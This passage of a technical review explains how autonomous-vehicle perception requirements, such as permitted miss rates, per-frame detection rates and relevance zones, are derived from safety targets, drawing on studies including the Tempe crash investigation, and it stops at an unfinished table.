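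The paper uses this detector only to illustrate the method. According to the paper, it is an academic system that finds around 90% of objects, and a production car with several cameras, lidars and radars should do much better. The number is also very uncertain, because three events are compatible with a true average of anywhere between about 0.6 and 8.8 in the same amount of driving, and because the calculation combines misses from one set of roads with exposure from another.

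### Separate limits for position, speed and distance

*Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the budget method by setting limits on errors in an object's position and speed, and by varying the permitted miss rate with distance.

Yu and colleagues first needed a stand-in for the planner, so they tested three driving models on 334 recorded cases from Chinese motorways in which another car cut in ahead. The "competent and careful driver" model from UN Regulation 157 collided in three cases. RSS and a third model based on fuzzy logic avoided every collision, and they chose RSS because it applies to more situations.

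Yu and colleagues' collision-severity model covers objects that the detector reports in the wrong place. It gives the largest position error that keeps the speed difference in a resulting collision to at most 50 km/h. For a car at 130 km/h behind another at 80 km/h, RSS requires a distance of 109.4 metres, and the largest permitted position error is 17 metres. If the car has 17 metres too little room and brakes at 6 m/s², it hits the other car, which has stopped by then, at √(2 × 6 × 17) ≈ 14.3 m/s, or 51 km/h. Yu and colleagues also derive a limit of about 10 km/h on the speed error, because a larger one could make the required distance wrong by more than 17 metres.

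The 17-metre limit depends heavily on the choice of 50 km/h. With 30 km/h, the speed above which Oboril and colleagues expect severe injuries, the same calculation gives a limit of only 5.8 metres. Yu and colleagues also leave position and speed errors out of the collision budget once a detector meets these limits. A detector that was often wrong by 16 metres would therefore comply, even though it could cause frequent collisions at almost 50 km/h.

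For objects that the detector misses altogether, they use what they call a Bayesian model. It is a version of the budget formula in which each distance band has its own miss rate pᵢ and exposure Eᵢ:

p₁E₁ + p₂E₂ + … + p₈E₈ ≤ 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The target comes from the US accident rate. To find Eᵢ, they simulated misses in recorded motorway traffic and counted how often a miss at that distance led to a collision. These are the permitted rates for misses lasting one second:

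| Distance to the vehicle ahead | Permitted misses per hour |
|---|---|
| 0–25 m | 5.08 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 25–50 m | 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 50–75 m | 2.63 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 75–100 m | 8.23 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100–125 m | 2.07 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 125–150 m | 4.65 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 150–175 m | 7.48 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 175–200 m | 1.56 × 10⁻³ |

Many other combinations would satisfy the inequality, but Yu and colleagues chose the one that minimizes total testing, since a stricter limit takes longer to demonstrate. For small miss rates, the test effort for a band is proportional to 1/pᵢ, so the total is lowest when pᵢ is proportional to 1/√Eᵢ. A band with a hundredth of another band's exposure therefore gets a limit ten times as loose. Yu and colleagues also require the limits to increase with distance, so the nearest band has the strictest limit even though exposure was highest at 25 to 50 metres.

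This table is more useful to a detector team than a single number, because detectors perform worse at long range and the requirement is looser there. The permitted rate at 175 to 200 metres is about 300 times the rate in the nearest band. But the figures assume that a miss lasts one second. A longer miss is more likely to end in a collision, so its permitted rate would be lower.

### Dividing a limit among components

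Many cars combine several detectors, and a tracker merges their results. To divide the tracker's limit among the detectors, Yu and colleagues use the Shapley value, a concept from game theory for sharing a joint result fairly among the players who produced it. Let f(S) be the result when only the components in the set S take part, and let n be the number of components. The Shapley value of component i is

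φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)],

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i. This is the average change that component i makes when the components join one at a time, taken over every possible order.

Suppose a tracker misses 48 objects in 1,000. Improving only the camera detector reduces this to 44, improving only the lidar detector reduces it to 18, and improving both reduces it to 8. The camera improvement removes 4 misses if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 7. The lidar improvement removes 30 if it comes first and 36 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 33. The two values add up to the total improvement of 40.

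The number of sets doubles with every added component, so Yu and colleagues estimated the Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear model. They used EagerMOT, a tracker that combines a camera detector with a lidar detector, on recordings from the KITTI data set. They gradually replaced the detectors' errors with correct results and recorded how the tracker's output changed. The table gives the Shapley values for the tracker's misses, along with the limits Yu and colleagues then allocated to the detectors.

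| Detector property | Shapley value | Allocated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: accuracy of boxes | −0.00189 | 87.8% |
| Camera: misses | 0.00300 | 9.67% |
| Camera: false alarms | 0.00043 | 74.45% |
| Lidar: accuracy of boxes | −0.04758 | 97.6% |
| Lidar: misses | 0.02310 | 3.49% |
| Lidar: false alarms | −0.00028 | 68.34% |

The accuracy of the lidar boxes matters most for this tracker, followed by the lidar's misses. The limits on false alarms are very loose because the calculation considers only the tracker's misses. In a separate calculation for the tracker's false alarms, the lidar's false alarms had the largest influence.

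The ranking is useful, but the percentages do not follow from the vehicle's safety target. Yu and colleagues required the linear model to predict a miss rate of at most 5.87 × 10⁻⁶, the limit for the 25 to 50 metre band. That limit is in misses per hour, whereas the tracker's starting miss rate in the model, 0.048, is a proportion. Even if the difference in units is ignored, inserting the printed values into the model gives about 0.001, which is more than 100 times the limit after allowing for rounding.

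The final check has the same problem. Yu and colleagues report a miss rate of 1.38 × 10⁻⁴ per frame and conclude that the tracker meets the requirement. Before any unit conversion, this number is more than 20 times the limit. At ten frames per second, it amounts to about five missed frames per hour, nearly a million times the permitted rate.

### Errors per decision and per hour

Limits from different sources can look further apart than they are. Lala (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, a set of conference slides, derives a limit of 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ misses per safety-critical decision, such as whether an object ahead is a person or a plastic bag. This looks about 900 times as strict as the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁶ from Oboril and colleagues. But Lala assumes 100 such decisions per hour in difficult conditions, so the hourly limit is

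5.5 × 10⁻⁹ × 100 = 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ misses per hour.

The real difference is a factor of nine. For easy conditions, Lala assumes ten decisions per hour and permits 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ misses per decision, which gives the same hourly rate of 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ misses.

That rate is the number of deaths per hour of human driving in the United States. Lala treats every miss as fatal, so the exposure is 1, and attributes all human-caused deaths to failures of perception. If perception failures caused only some of those deaths, the limit would be stricter. Lala thinks drivers in difficult conditions probably make a critical decision every few seconds. At 1,000 decisions per hour, the limit per decision would be 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the hourly limit would not change.

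An hourly rate also makes it easier to judge a detector's score. Lala describes a miss rate of 0.01% to 0.1% as excellent for machine learning. At 100 critical decisions per hour, that means one miss every 10 to 100 hours.

### Why a single limit misallocates effort

A uniform limit does not reflect differences in exposure. In the motorway case, the range from 80 to 100 km/h accounts for 23% of driving time but 36% of the predicted collisions. If a team reduced misses in that range from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, it could allow 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ at higher speeds and still meet the target. This trade would be worthwhile if errors in the lower range were easier to fix. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) similarly proposes a separate failure budget for each driving condition of an emergency-braking system. The weighted sum of the budgets must stay within 10⁻⁹ per hour.

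Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, compare situations in more detail. Their model divides driving into eight states according to whether the car is in an intersection, whether it is going faster than 15 m/s (54 km/h), and whether a hazard requires it to brake. They used recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads to estimate how often cars move between these states. When a hazard appears, the car may briefly overlook it, which can lead to an accident. The model counts accidents at high speed as serious and accidents at low speed as minor.

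They then made the detector fail in one braking state at a time, always with the same probability per hazard. Failures mattered most in fast driving between intersections, followed by fast driving in intersections, slow driving in intersections, and slow driving elsewhere. They conclude that developers should improve perception in that order. A uniform limit would require the same effort in all four situations.

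The ranking depends on the roads and on the type of accident. In the recordings, cars went from fast driving to fast braking 2,870 times between intersections and only twice inside one, so the model has little data on the second case. The model also covers only collisions between four-wheeled vehicles. It counts a collision at 50 km/h as minor, but such a collision could easily kill a pedestrian, so slow driving near crosswalks would probably rank much higher for a pedestrian detector.

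The same model casts doubt on giving the whole budget to perception. When perception had a 10⁻³ probability of overlooking a hazard in any braking state and the planner never failed if detection was immediate, the probability of a serious accident within 9,100 hours was about 0.001. When perception was perfect and the planner had a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, it was 0.012. Even rare planning failures can therefore use up a large part of the budget, but the comparison does not show that planners are the weaker component, because the two inputs are in different units.

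### If misses cluster in dangerous situations

Multiplying an average error rate by exposure assumes that errors are no more likely in dangerous situations than in safe ones. If every miss on the motorway happened in a dangerous situation, the collision rate would equal the miss rate, five times what the formula predicts. If a car spent only 0.1% of its time where missing a pedestrian would cause a collision, the formula could underestimate the collision rate by a factor of 1,000. Low exposure makes the requirement look easy to meet, but it also makes the result more dependent on this assumption.

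There is reason to expect some clustering. Rain, for example, lengthens braking distances and can also degrade a lidar's measurements. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested whether a PointPillars system that met a limit on false detections under one condition also met it under another. With settings chosen for clear weather, the system exceeded some limits in rain, and with settings chosen for short distances, it exceeded some at long distances. These results treat frames as independent. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, they had too little data to show that the system met any limit. Their limits also concern false detections, so the evidence on misses is indirect.

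A further problem is that the definition of a safety-relevant miss already includes part of the exposure. Suppose that a car spends 20% of its time too close to the vehicle ahead, that any miss during this time causes a crash, and that the detector makes one miss in every 100 hours spent this close. The car then crashes once in 500 hours of driving. A tester who counts safety-relevant misses will also find one in 500 hours, because misses at longer distances don't count. Multiplying this rate by the 20% exposure gives one crash in 2,500 hours, a fifth of the true rate.

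The solution is to measure the error rate per hour spent in dangerous situations. Multiplying that rate by the exposure gives the right answer whether or not errors cluster. The Lyft test also had a bias in the other direction, because assuming that every vehicle ahead was stationary made many harmless misses count as severe. It is unclear which effect was larger.

### If automated cars drive differently

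HighD shows how often human drivers get into dangerous situations, but Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that an automated car may do so more or less often. If keeping larger gaps halved how often the car got into them, the permitted miss rate would double to about 10⁻⁵ per hour. They also found that the distribution of speeds in HighD still changed noticeably with each additional recording, so the dataset does not fully represent even human driving on German motorways.

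Putze and colleagues object more generally that exposure depends on the automated system as well as the road. A vehicle that drives mostly on motorways will meet more trucks, and one that may drive itself only behind another vehicle will always have a vehicle ahead that it could hit. They therefore want developers to validate exposure for each system, or at least justify taking it from other data.

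The detector can change the exposure too. A human driver who sees a slower car ahead brakes long before the gap becomes dangerous. An automated car that misses it keeps its speed and closes the gap, so a long miss can itself create the dangerous situation. Data from attentive human drivers do not include such cases. Developers could measure exposure in the automated fleet, but they would have to repeat the measurement after every significant change to the planner or the detector.

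### If one miss lasts for many frames

Oboril and colleagues treat every missed frame as a new error, so their result depends on the sensor's frame rate. At ten frames per second, the 17 missed frames in the Lyft test would have been about 34, and the calculated collision rate would have doubled, even though the misses would have lasted just as long. Counting the three separate misses instead gives 2.1 misses per hour and about 2.3 hours between collisions, nearly six times the published figure.

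Counting separate misses ignores how long each one lasts, and a long run of missed frames is more dangerous than the same number scattered over time. Oboril and colleagues acknowledged this and planned to include duration in a later version of their model.

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem by dividing the crash budget among patterns of errors instead of single frames. One pattern is missing objects within 20 metres in at least 30% of the frames of a manoeuvre. Its share of the budget depends on how often the traffic situation occurs, how often the detector produces the pattern in that situation, and how often the combination ends in a crash. The paper also sets separate limits for different perception conditions.

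A car approaching a crosswalk at 60 km/h could hit a pedestrian if the detector misses them in every frame until the car is 27 metres away and can no longer stop in time. If the car encounters a pedestrian every half hour and is permitted one collision per million hours, the detector can fail this way in at most one encounter in two million. To derive a per-frame detection rate from this limit, an engineer also needs to know how strongly misses in successive frames are correlated.

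## From one missed object to a detection rate per frame

To turn a limit on completely missed pedestrians into a detection rate per frame, an engineer first counts the frames available before the car must brake. The count is simple geometry, but the allowed miss rate per frame can change by many orders of magnitude depending on how misses in successive frames are assumed to be correlated.

### Counting the frames

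Suppose the detector can first see a pedestrian at distance R. The car travels at speed v, takes time t_r to react and then brakes at a constant rate a. It must start reacting at least v·t_r + v²/2a before the crosswalk, so with a frame rate of f it gets

N = f · (R − v·t_r − v²/2a) / v

frames in which a detection is still early enough.

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car covers 6.9 metres while reacting and 16.1 metres while braking. The last safe point is therefore 23 metres from the pedestrian. If R is 60 metres, the car has 37 metres, or 2.66 seconds, to detect the pedestrian. At ten frames a second, that is 26 complete frames.

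If a single detection is enough to make the car brake, and the detector misses the pedestrian in each frame with probability q, independently of the other frames, then the probability of missing the pedestrian in all 26 frames is q²⁶. This stays below one in a million if q is below 10^(−6/26) ≈ 0.59, so the detector needs a detection rate of only about 41% per frame. PointPillars, with 62% to 66% in the distance bands given earlier, would easily meet this requirement.

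The required rate depends heavily on R. If the detector can detect pedestrians only within 40 metres, it gets 12 frames and needs a rate of 68%, which PointPillars does not reach. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 30 metres ahead, it gets five frames and needs a rate of 94%. A requirement must therefore specify both the rate and the distance at which the pedestrian becomes visible.

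### Misses that persist

Now suppose that the detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000 in every frame of the approach, perhaps because of unusual clothing or posture. Even if it finds everyone else in every frame, the car's miss rate is at least 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the limit. More frames don't help, and the average detection rate doesn't reveal the problem because it can still be 99.99%.

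If h is the share of encounters with an invisible pedestrian, the probability of a complete miss is

h + (1 − h) · qᴺ.

For a limit of one in a million, h must be below one in a million whatever q is. The engineer must also divide the limit between the two terms. Allowing 1% of it for independent misses requires q²⁶ ≤ 10⁻⁸, or a detection rate of 51%. Raising the per-frame rate from 41% to 51% therefore leaves 99% of the limit for persistent misses. Raising the average rate further has almost no benefit unless it also reduces h.

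Many pedestrians are hard to detect without being invisible. If a group makes up a share w of all encounters, and misses within the group are independent, the group alone stays within the limit B if its detection rate is at least 1 − (B/w)^(1/N). These are the rates for 26 frames and a limit of one in a million:

| Share of encounters | Minimum detection rate per frame |
|---|---|
| All | 41% |
| 1 in 100 | 30% |
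| 1 in 10,000 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0% |

Each row assumes that one group uses up the whole limit, so the detection rates have to be slightly higher if several groups share it. A detector that finds only 10% of the pedestrians in the 1-in-10,000 group would exceed the limit by a factor of more than six, however well it performed elsewhere. Separate minimum rates for darkness, rain or wheelchair users can prevent this, but only for groups that someone has identified. The limit on h also has to cover the groups that nobody has identified.

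Misses can also come in long runs that eventually end, as in the two-state Markov chain used to simulate detectors. If a detector misses 10% of frames on average and r is the probability that it misses the next frame after a miss, it misses all 26 frames with probability 0.1 × r²⁵. To meet the limit, r must be at most 0.63, so after any miss the detector has to find the pedestrian in the next frame at least 37% of the time. A detector team can measure r on labelled recordings if it keeps the frames in order.

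Simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* support limiting the length of gaps in detection. A car using the Apollo planner followed another vehicle to a red light while the simulator hid that vehicle for random intervals. The share of runs without a collision rose with the share of frames in which the vehicle was visible, but only up to about 75%. Gap length had a much larger effect, and with short gaps the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate.

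### When one detection is not enough

A car that braked after a single detection would react to every false alarm, so most systems combine several frames before they act. For the 26-frame approach, requiring detections in any six frames instead of one raises the required detection rate per frame from 41% to 67%, if misses are independent.

Trackers also keep an object in the world model for a while after the detector loses it. Salay and colleagues calculated the effect for PointPillars in a car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. Their tracker dropped an object after nine consecutive missed frames. In the worst case, a crash then required another 0.48 seconds without braking, or five frames at ten frames a second. A crash therefore required at least 14 misses, in an approach of at most 55 frames. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same rule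 of nine misses plus five.

Salay and colleagues treated any 14 misses as a crash, even if they were scattered. This is cautious, because two separate runs of nine, for example, would do no harm. For independent misses with probability q, the result is a binomial sum:

P(at least 14 misses) = Σ C(55, k) · qᵏ · (1 − q)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 14 to 55.

In ordinary scenes, the detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 frames. Allowing for sampling error raised this rate to 6.7%, which gives a probability of 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ per approach. In crowded scenes, the measured rate was lower, at 4.5%, but there were only 67 frames, so the same allowance raised it to 11%. The resulting probability was 2.06 × 10⁻³, about 180 times as high. Crowded scenes made up 3.5% of the data but contributed 89% of the total probability of 10⁻⁴. When a crash requires many missed frames, a small uncertainty in the per-frame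 miss rate causes a very large uncertainty in the probability per approach.

The calculation assumes that misses in different frames are independent, which Salay and colleagues consider reasonable for typical cars but not for unusual ones. In their view, rain may cause independent misses, but a car with an awkwardly reflective surface will probably stay undetected from frame to frame. If one stopped car in 10,000 were like that, the total crash probability would double.

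### A worked requirement from aviation

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a per-image rate from a safety target. The system uses a camera and neural network to detect No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis, so that the crew can stop before a restricted area. The safety assessment permits at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per taxi operation.

The system decides from 12 consecutive images, a number Pai takes from an earlier study of the same system. This number is consistent with the frame formula. At a speed of 30 knots (15.4 m/s), with a detection distance of 85 metres, three seconds for the pilot to react and braking at 6 m/s², 18.9 metres, or 1.2 seconds, remain for detection. Twelve images in that time would require about ten per second, a rate the paper does not state.

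The system confirms a sign if at least six of the 12 images contain a detection, in any order, and rejects it if at least seven do not. If each image is an independent trial with miss probability q, the probability of missing the sign is

P(at least 7 misses) = Σ C(12, k) · qᵏ · (1 − q)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12.

This equals the target at q ≈ 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at q = 0.1 to leave a margin, so the network has to detect at least 90% of signs per image. At q = 0.1, the system would miss one sign in 20,000, which is a quarter of the rate the target permits.

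The same formula shows how the confirmation rule affects the requirement:

| Detections needed out of 12 | Highest permitted miss probability per image |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.124 |
| 7 | 0.08 |

The earlier study used a less exact Poisson model, required five detections and permitted a miss probability of 0.19. By the binomial formula, that combination misses 4 × 10⁻⁴ of signs, twice the target. Requiring fewer detections makes the network's task easier but lets more false alarms through. Pai leaves false alarms to future work and acknowledges that omitting them makes the requirements too optimistic.

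Pai also requires a "tolerable miss ratio" of at most 0.187 per 12-image window. This is the mean number of misses plus one standard deviation, divided by the window length, or (1.2 + 1.04)/12. The limit seems to add nothing useful. If it applies to every window, it allows two misses but not three, and a network that meets the 0.1 requirement exactly would break it in 11% of windows. It would be too loose as a limit on the long-run average, because a network with a miss probability of 0.187 would miss about 13 times as many signs as the target permits.

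Successive images of the same sign are not independent. Pai acknowledges this but argues that the binomial model serves only to set the requirements, which developers must then verify on real, correlated image sequences. This works because the requirements still include the original target for missed signs, which the per-image figure cannot replace. Suppose a network fails to detect one sign in ten in any image, perhaps because those signs have an older design, and detects all the others in every image. Its per-image detection rate is 90%, but it misses 500 times as many signs as permitted.

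### Adding a second sensor

A second sensor gives the car another chance to detect the pedestrian, as another frame does, and how much it helps also depends on whether the failures are independent. If a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 for the whole approach, and their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. But an obstacle such as a parked van can hide a pedestrian from every sensor on the car. If this happens in a share c of encounters, the car misses the pedestrian in at least that share, just as it did with pedestrians who were invisible in every frame.

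Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, express the link as a correlation ρ. If each of two systems fails with a small probability p, both fail together with probability

p_both ≈ ρ·p + p².

If two sensors each miss a pedestrian with probability p = 0.001, a correlation of 0.01 between their misses raises the probability that both miss from one in a million to 11 in a million. If each sensor instead misses one pedestrian in 2,000, the correlation can be at most 0.0015 to keep the joint failure probability within one in a million.

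Gottschalk and colleagues measured much higher correlations between pairs of neural networks classifying small images of handwritten letters, animals and vehicles. Networks trained on the same images had correlations of 0.71 to 0.74. Training them on separate images reduced the correlations to between 0.57 and 0.66, while changing the architecture made almost no difference. On the letters, this means that when one network was wrong, the other was also wrong about 60% of the time. A special training method could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different views of a three-dimensional digit helped more, but not enough to treat the networks as independent.

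At a correlation of 0.58, each system could miss at most about one pedestrian in 580,000, so adding the second system would hardly relax the requirement. The experiments show that developing two systems separately is weak evidence that they fail independently. They don't establish that a camera and a lidar are this strongly correlated, because they used toy images, error rates of roughly 10% to 35%, and no real lidar or radar. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the combined system directly.

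Opinions differ on how independently real sensors fail. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), which introduced the RSS rules, assumes that misses by camera, radar and lidar are approximately independent. It argues that this holds even though bad weather affects more than one of them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) considers independence reasonable for isolated problems, such as sunlight that blinds a camera but not a radar, but less so for software and calibration faults. A frozen or delayed data stream corrupts measurements before the system combines them, and a calibration fault can shift the sensors' positions relative to one another while each still appears to work normally.

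*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that sensors whose data feed a single world model are redundant but not independent. It proposes separate channels, for example one using cameras and another using radar and lidar, each able to drive the car safely on its own. This removes a shared fusion program as a common cause of misses, but the parked van remains one. The limit on joint misses must therefore still apply to whole encounters with the complete set of sensors.

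### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and its system reported no sensor failures. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the collision, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

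| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
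| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The errors shared two software causes. First, according to the NTSB, the design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, so the correct label was unlikely in any frame. Second, the system discarded an object's tracking history whenever its label changed. It then had no record of the woman's movement towards the car's lane and usually treated her as stationary.

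The system recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay that Uber had added out of concern about false alarms. The car was already too close to stop within the system's braking limits, which capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³. Under those limits, the car needed roughly 42 metres to stop from its speed of about 45 mph (20 m/s). It came within that distance a little over two seconds before impact, more than three seconds after the first detection.

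The woman would have counted as detected for most of the approach under a test that required only some reported object at her position, but as missed in every frame under one that required the label "pedestrian". Neither test would have shown that the system lost the information needed to predict her path each time it changed her label. To cover this failure, an engineer needs a limit on how often the system may lose an object's history during one encounter.

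Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. This change alone might not have prevented the crash, because even when a label lasted long enough to build some history, the system predicted that the woman would travel along the next lane.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* reproduced the loss of history in simulation. The detector found a jaywalking pedestrian in every frame, a detection rate of 100%, but the simulator randomly made the system lose track of objects it had already detected. As the probability of losing the track approached 50%, the planner could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake.

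## Which missed objects count

The limits on misses apply to pedestrians the car could hit. A recording of city driving also contains pedestrians behind the car, on distant pavements and in the middle of groups, so a detector's measured miss rate depends on which pedestrians the tester counts. Oboril and colleagues counted only errors that change the planner's safety decision. Other researchers look for rules that a tester can apply to any labelled recording.

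### Zones that contain every dangerous object

Topan, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation*, draw a zone around the car and require good detection only inside it. A zone is complete if it contains every safety-critical object, and sound if it contains nothing else. Completeness is essential because the requirement doesn't cover objects outside the zone. A zone that isn't sound only makes the requirement stricter than necessary.

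Simple rules tend to be incomplete because they assume how other drivers will behave. Two cars in neighbouring lanes never touch if both brake in a straight line, but they may collide if one of them swerves. Topan and colleagues therefore call a vehicle critical if any steering and acceleration within set limits could bring it into contact with the car before the car has stopped. They find these cases with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory that works backwards from the collision:

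1. Five numbers describe the situation: the other vehicle's relative position (two numbers), its relative heading, and the two speeds. Together they form the state z, which changes at a rate f(z, u, w) when the car applies the controls u and the other vehicle applies w.
2. The function ℓ(z) gives the distance between the two vehicles' outlines and is negative if they overlap.
3. V(z, t) is the lowest value that ℓ can reach within |t| seconds if both vehicles do everything they can to collide. It solves ∂V/∂t + min{0, H} = 0 with V(z, 0) = ℓ(z), where H is the minimum of ∇V · f over all permitted u and w.
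4. The zone consists of all states with V < 0.

In this calculation the car takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 3.5 m/s², while free to steer in any direction within its limits. The calculation assumes that the car steers into the obstacle, which makes the zone valid for every planner that reacts and brakes at least that well. The model also ignores walls, other traffic and the time needed to turn the wheel, but these omissions can only enlarge the zone, so it stays complete. Solving the equation on a grid of 7.2 million states took 228 seconds, and looking up one object afterwards takes 4.5 milliseconds.

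Topan and colleagues tested the zone on false alarms, since a vehicle falsely detected inside it could make the car brake harder than 3.5 m/s² and cause a rear-end collision. A detector run on nuScenes produced 4,644 false vehicle detections, and only 35 were inside the zone. A circle with the car's stopping distance as its radius contained 305, yet it left out 13 of the 35. At 10 m/s the circle reaches 24 metres, but an oncoming vehicle at the same speed covers 34 metres while the car is stopping.

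They left misses, pedestrians and cyclists to future work, so these figures don't show what share of missed pedestrians matters. A rough pedestrian zone can be worked out from the car's stopping distance and time. The car from the earlier frame count needs 23 metres and 2.8 seconds to stop from 50 km/h. In that time a pedestrian walks about 4 metres at 5 km/h, or runs about 12 metres at 15 km/h. If the car drives straight, the zone is therefore 23 metres long and has to extend up to 12 metres to each side of the car's path to include runners, compared with up to 4 metres for walkers alone.

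The car can still stop for a pedestrian it detects outside this zone, but it may be too late for one it first detects inside. A tester who measures the detection rate only inside the zone would therefore count many detections that come too late. If the car needs six frames to confirm a pedestrian, at ten frames per second, the tester has to extend the zone by another 8 metres to cover the distance the car travels in that time.

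Zones can be smaller if the engineer knows what the car is about to do. In *Refining Obstacle Perception Safety Zones via Maneuver-Based Decomposition* (2023), zones for specific manoeuvres were up to 76% smaller than the general ones and still complete. However, using them ties the perception requirement more closely to the planner.

### Weighting objects by danger

A zone divides objects into relevant and irrelevant ones. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2022) instead weights each object by its distance from the car, how close the two will come if both keep their present speed and direction, and how soon they will be closest.

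Suppose a car is travelling at 14 m/s (50 km/h), and a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side. If the pedestrian is walking towards the car's path at 1.4 m/s, the two will meet in 2.1 seconds, so the pedestrian gets a high weight. If the pedestrian is standing at the kerb, the closest distance is 3 metres and the weight is lower, even though the car will still hit them if they step off at that moment. The reachability zone would include the pedestrian in both cases, because it is based on what they could do next.

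Ceccarelli and Montecchi use the weights to compute a safety-weighted detection rate and a corresponding version of precision, then combine the two into one score. They compared nine detectors on nuScenes, and in several settings the detectors that ranked best by the benchmark's own score did not rank best by theirs.

In a weighted average, detections of less important objects can still make up for a dangerous miss. Suppose one pedestrian has a weight of 1, twenty others have a weight of 0.1 each, and the detection rate is the detected weight divided by the total weight. A detector that misses only the first pedestrian scores 67%, and so does one that finds the first pedestrian but misses ten of the others.

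*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025; first published several years earlier) largely avoids this. The metric predicts where every object will be over slightly more than the car's braking time, and counts a missed object as safety-critical if it comes closer to the car than the RSS safety distance. It then estimates how severe the collision would be and multiplies the frame's score by 0.9 if the collision would have almost no effect, 0.75 if it risks minor injury, 0.5 if it risks serious injury, and 0 if a death is probable, which cancels everything the detector got right in that frame. The braking time depends on the weather, so if snow halves the car's deceleration, the prediction covers twice as many seconds and more objects count as critical.

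Scores like these can rank detectors, but Topan and colleagues argue that they can't show whether a detector is good enough, because no particular score corresponds to acceptable safety. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) comes closer to a usable requirement. It sorts objects into three ranks of collision risk and reports a separate detection rate for each. An engineer can then set a minimum rate for the most dangerous rank, and high rates in the other ranks can't make up for falling below it.

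Researchers haven't agreed on a formula for measuring danger. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) compare the candidates in *Criticality Metrics for Relevance Classification in Safety Evaluation of Object Detection*, and describe their comparison as the first in-depth one. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduces what it describes as the first dataset whose relevance labels account for the objects' movement.

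### Counting what the planner needs to know

Zones and weights still count every pedestrian in a group, although the planner needs to know about only one of them to stop. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, therefore build the confusion matrix from the statements on which the planner acts, such as "there is a pedestrian" and "there is another obstacle". They call this a proposition-labelled confusion matrix:

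1. Divide the car's surroundings into areas, for example by distance.
2. For each frame and area, use the human labels to establish which statements are true.
3. Establish which statements would be true if the detector's output were correct.
4. Add one to the matrix entry for that pair of results.

Two statements give four possible labels: pedestrian only, obstacle only, both, or neither. The resulting matrix goes into the same Markov chain as before.

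Badithela and colleagues first tried this in 2023 with YOLOv3, a camera-based detector trained on a different dataset. Within ten metres, the detector found 31 of 152 pedestrians, or 20%. By the new count, it reported at least one pedestrian in 27 of the 101 frames that contained any, or 27%. The computed probability of meeting the safety specification also rose but stayed low, at around 20% for a car with a top speed of one cell per step.

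### PointPillars on nuScenes

The thesis chapter *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* repeats the study with PointPillars on 6,019 lidar samples from nuScenes. The recordings contain 2,907 pedestrians at 1 to 10 metres. PointPillars labelled 1,849 of them as pedestrians, a detection rate of 0.64. It labelled 56 as other obstacles and missed the other 1,002.

Badithela counted the results for each object, for each ten-metre-deep ring around the car, and for each patch of a ring about as wide as a car (2.5 metres). Each count gives the share of correct pedestrian reports. The counts for rings and patches include only those that contained pedestrians and no other obstacles.

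| Distance | Each pedestrian | Each ring | Each patch |
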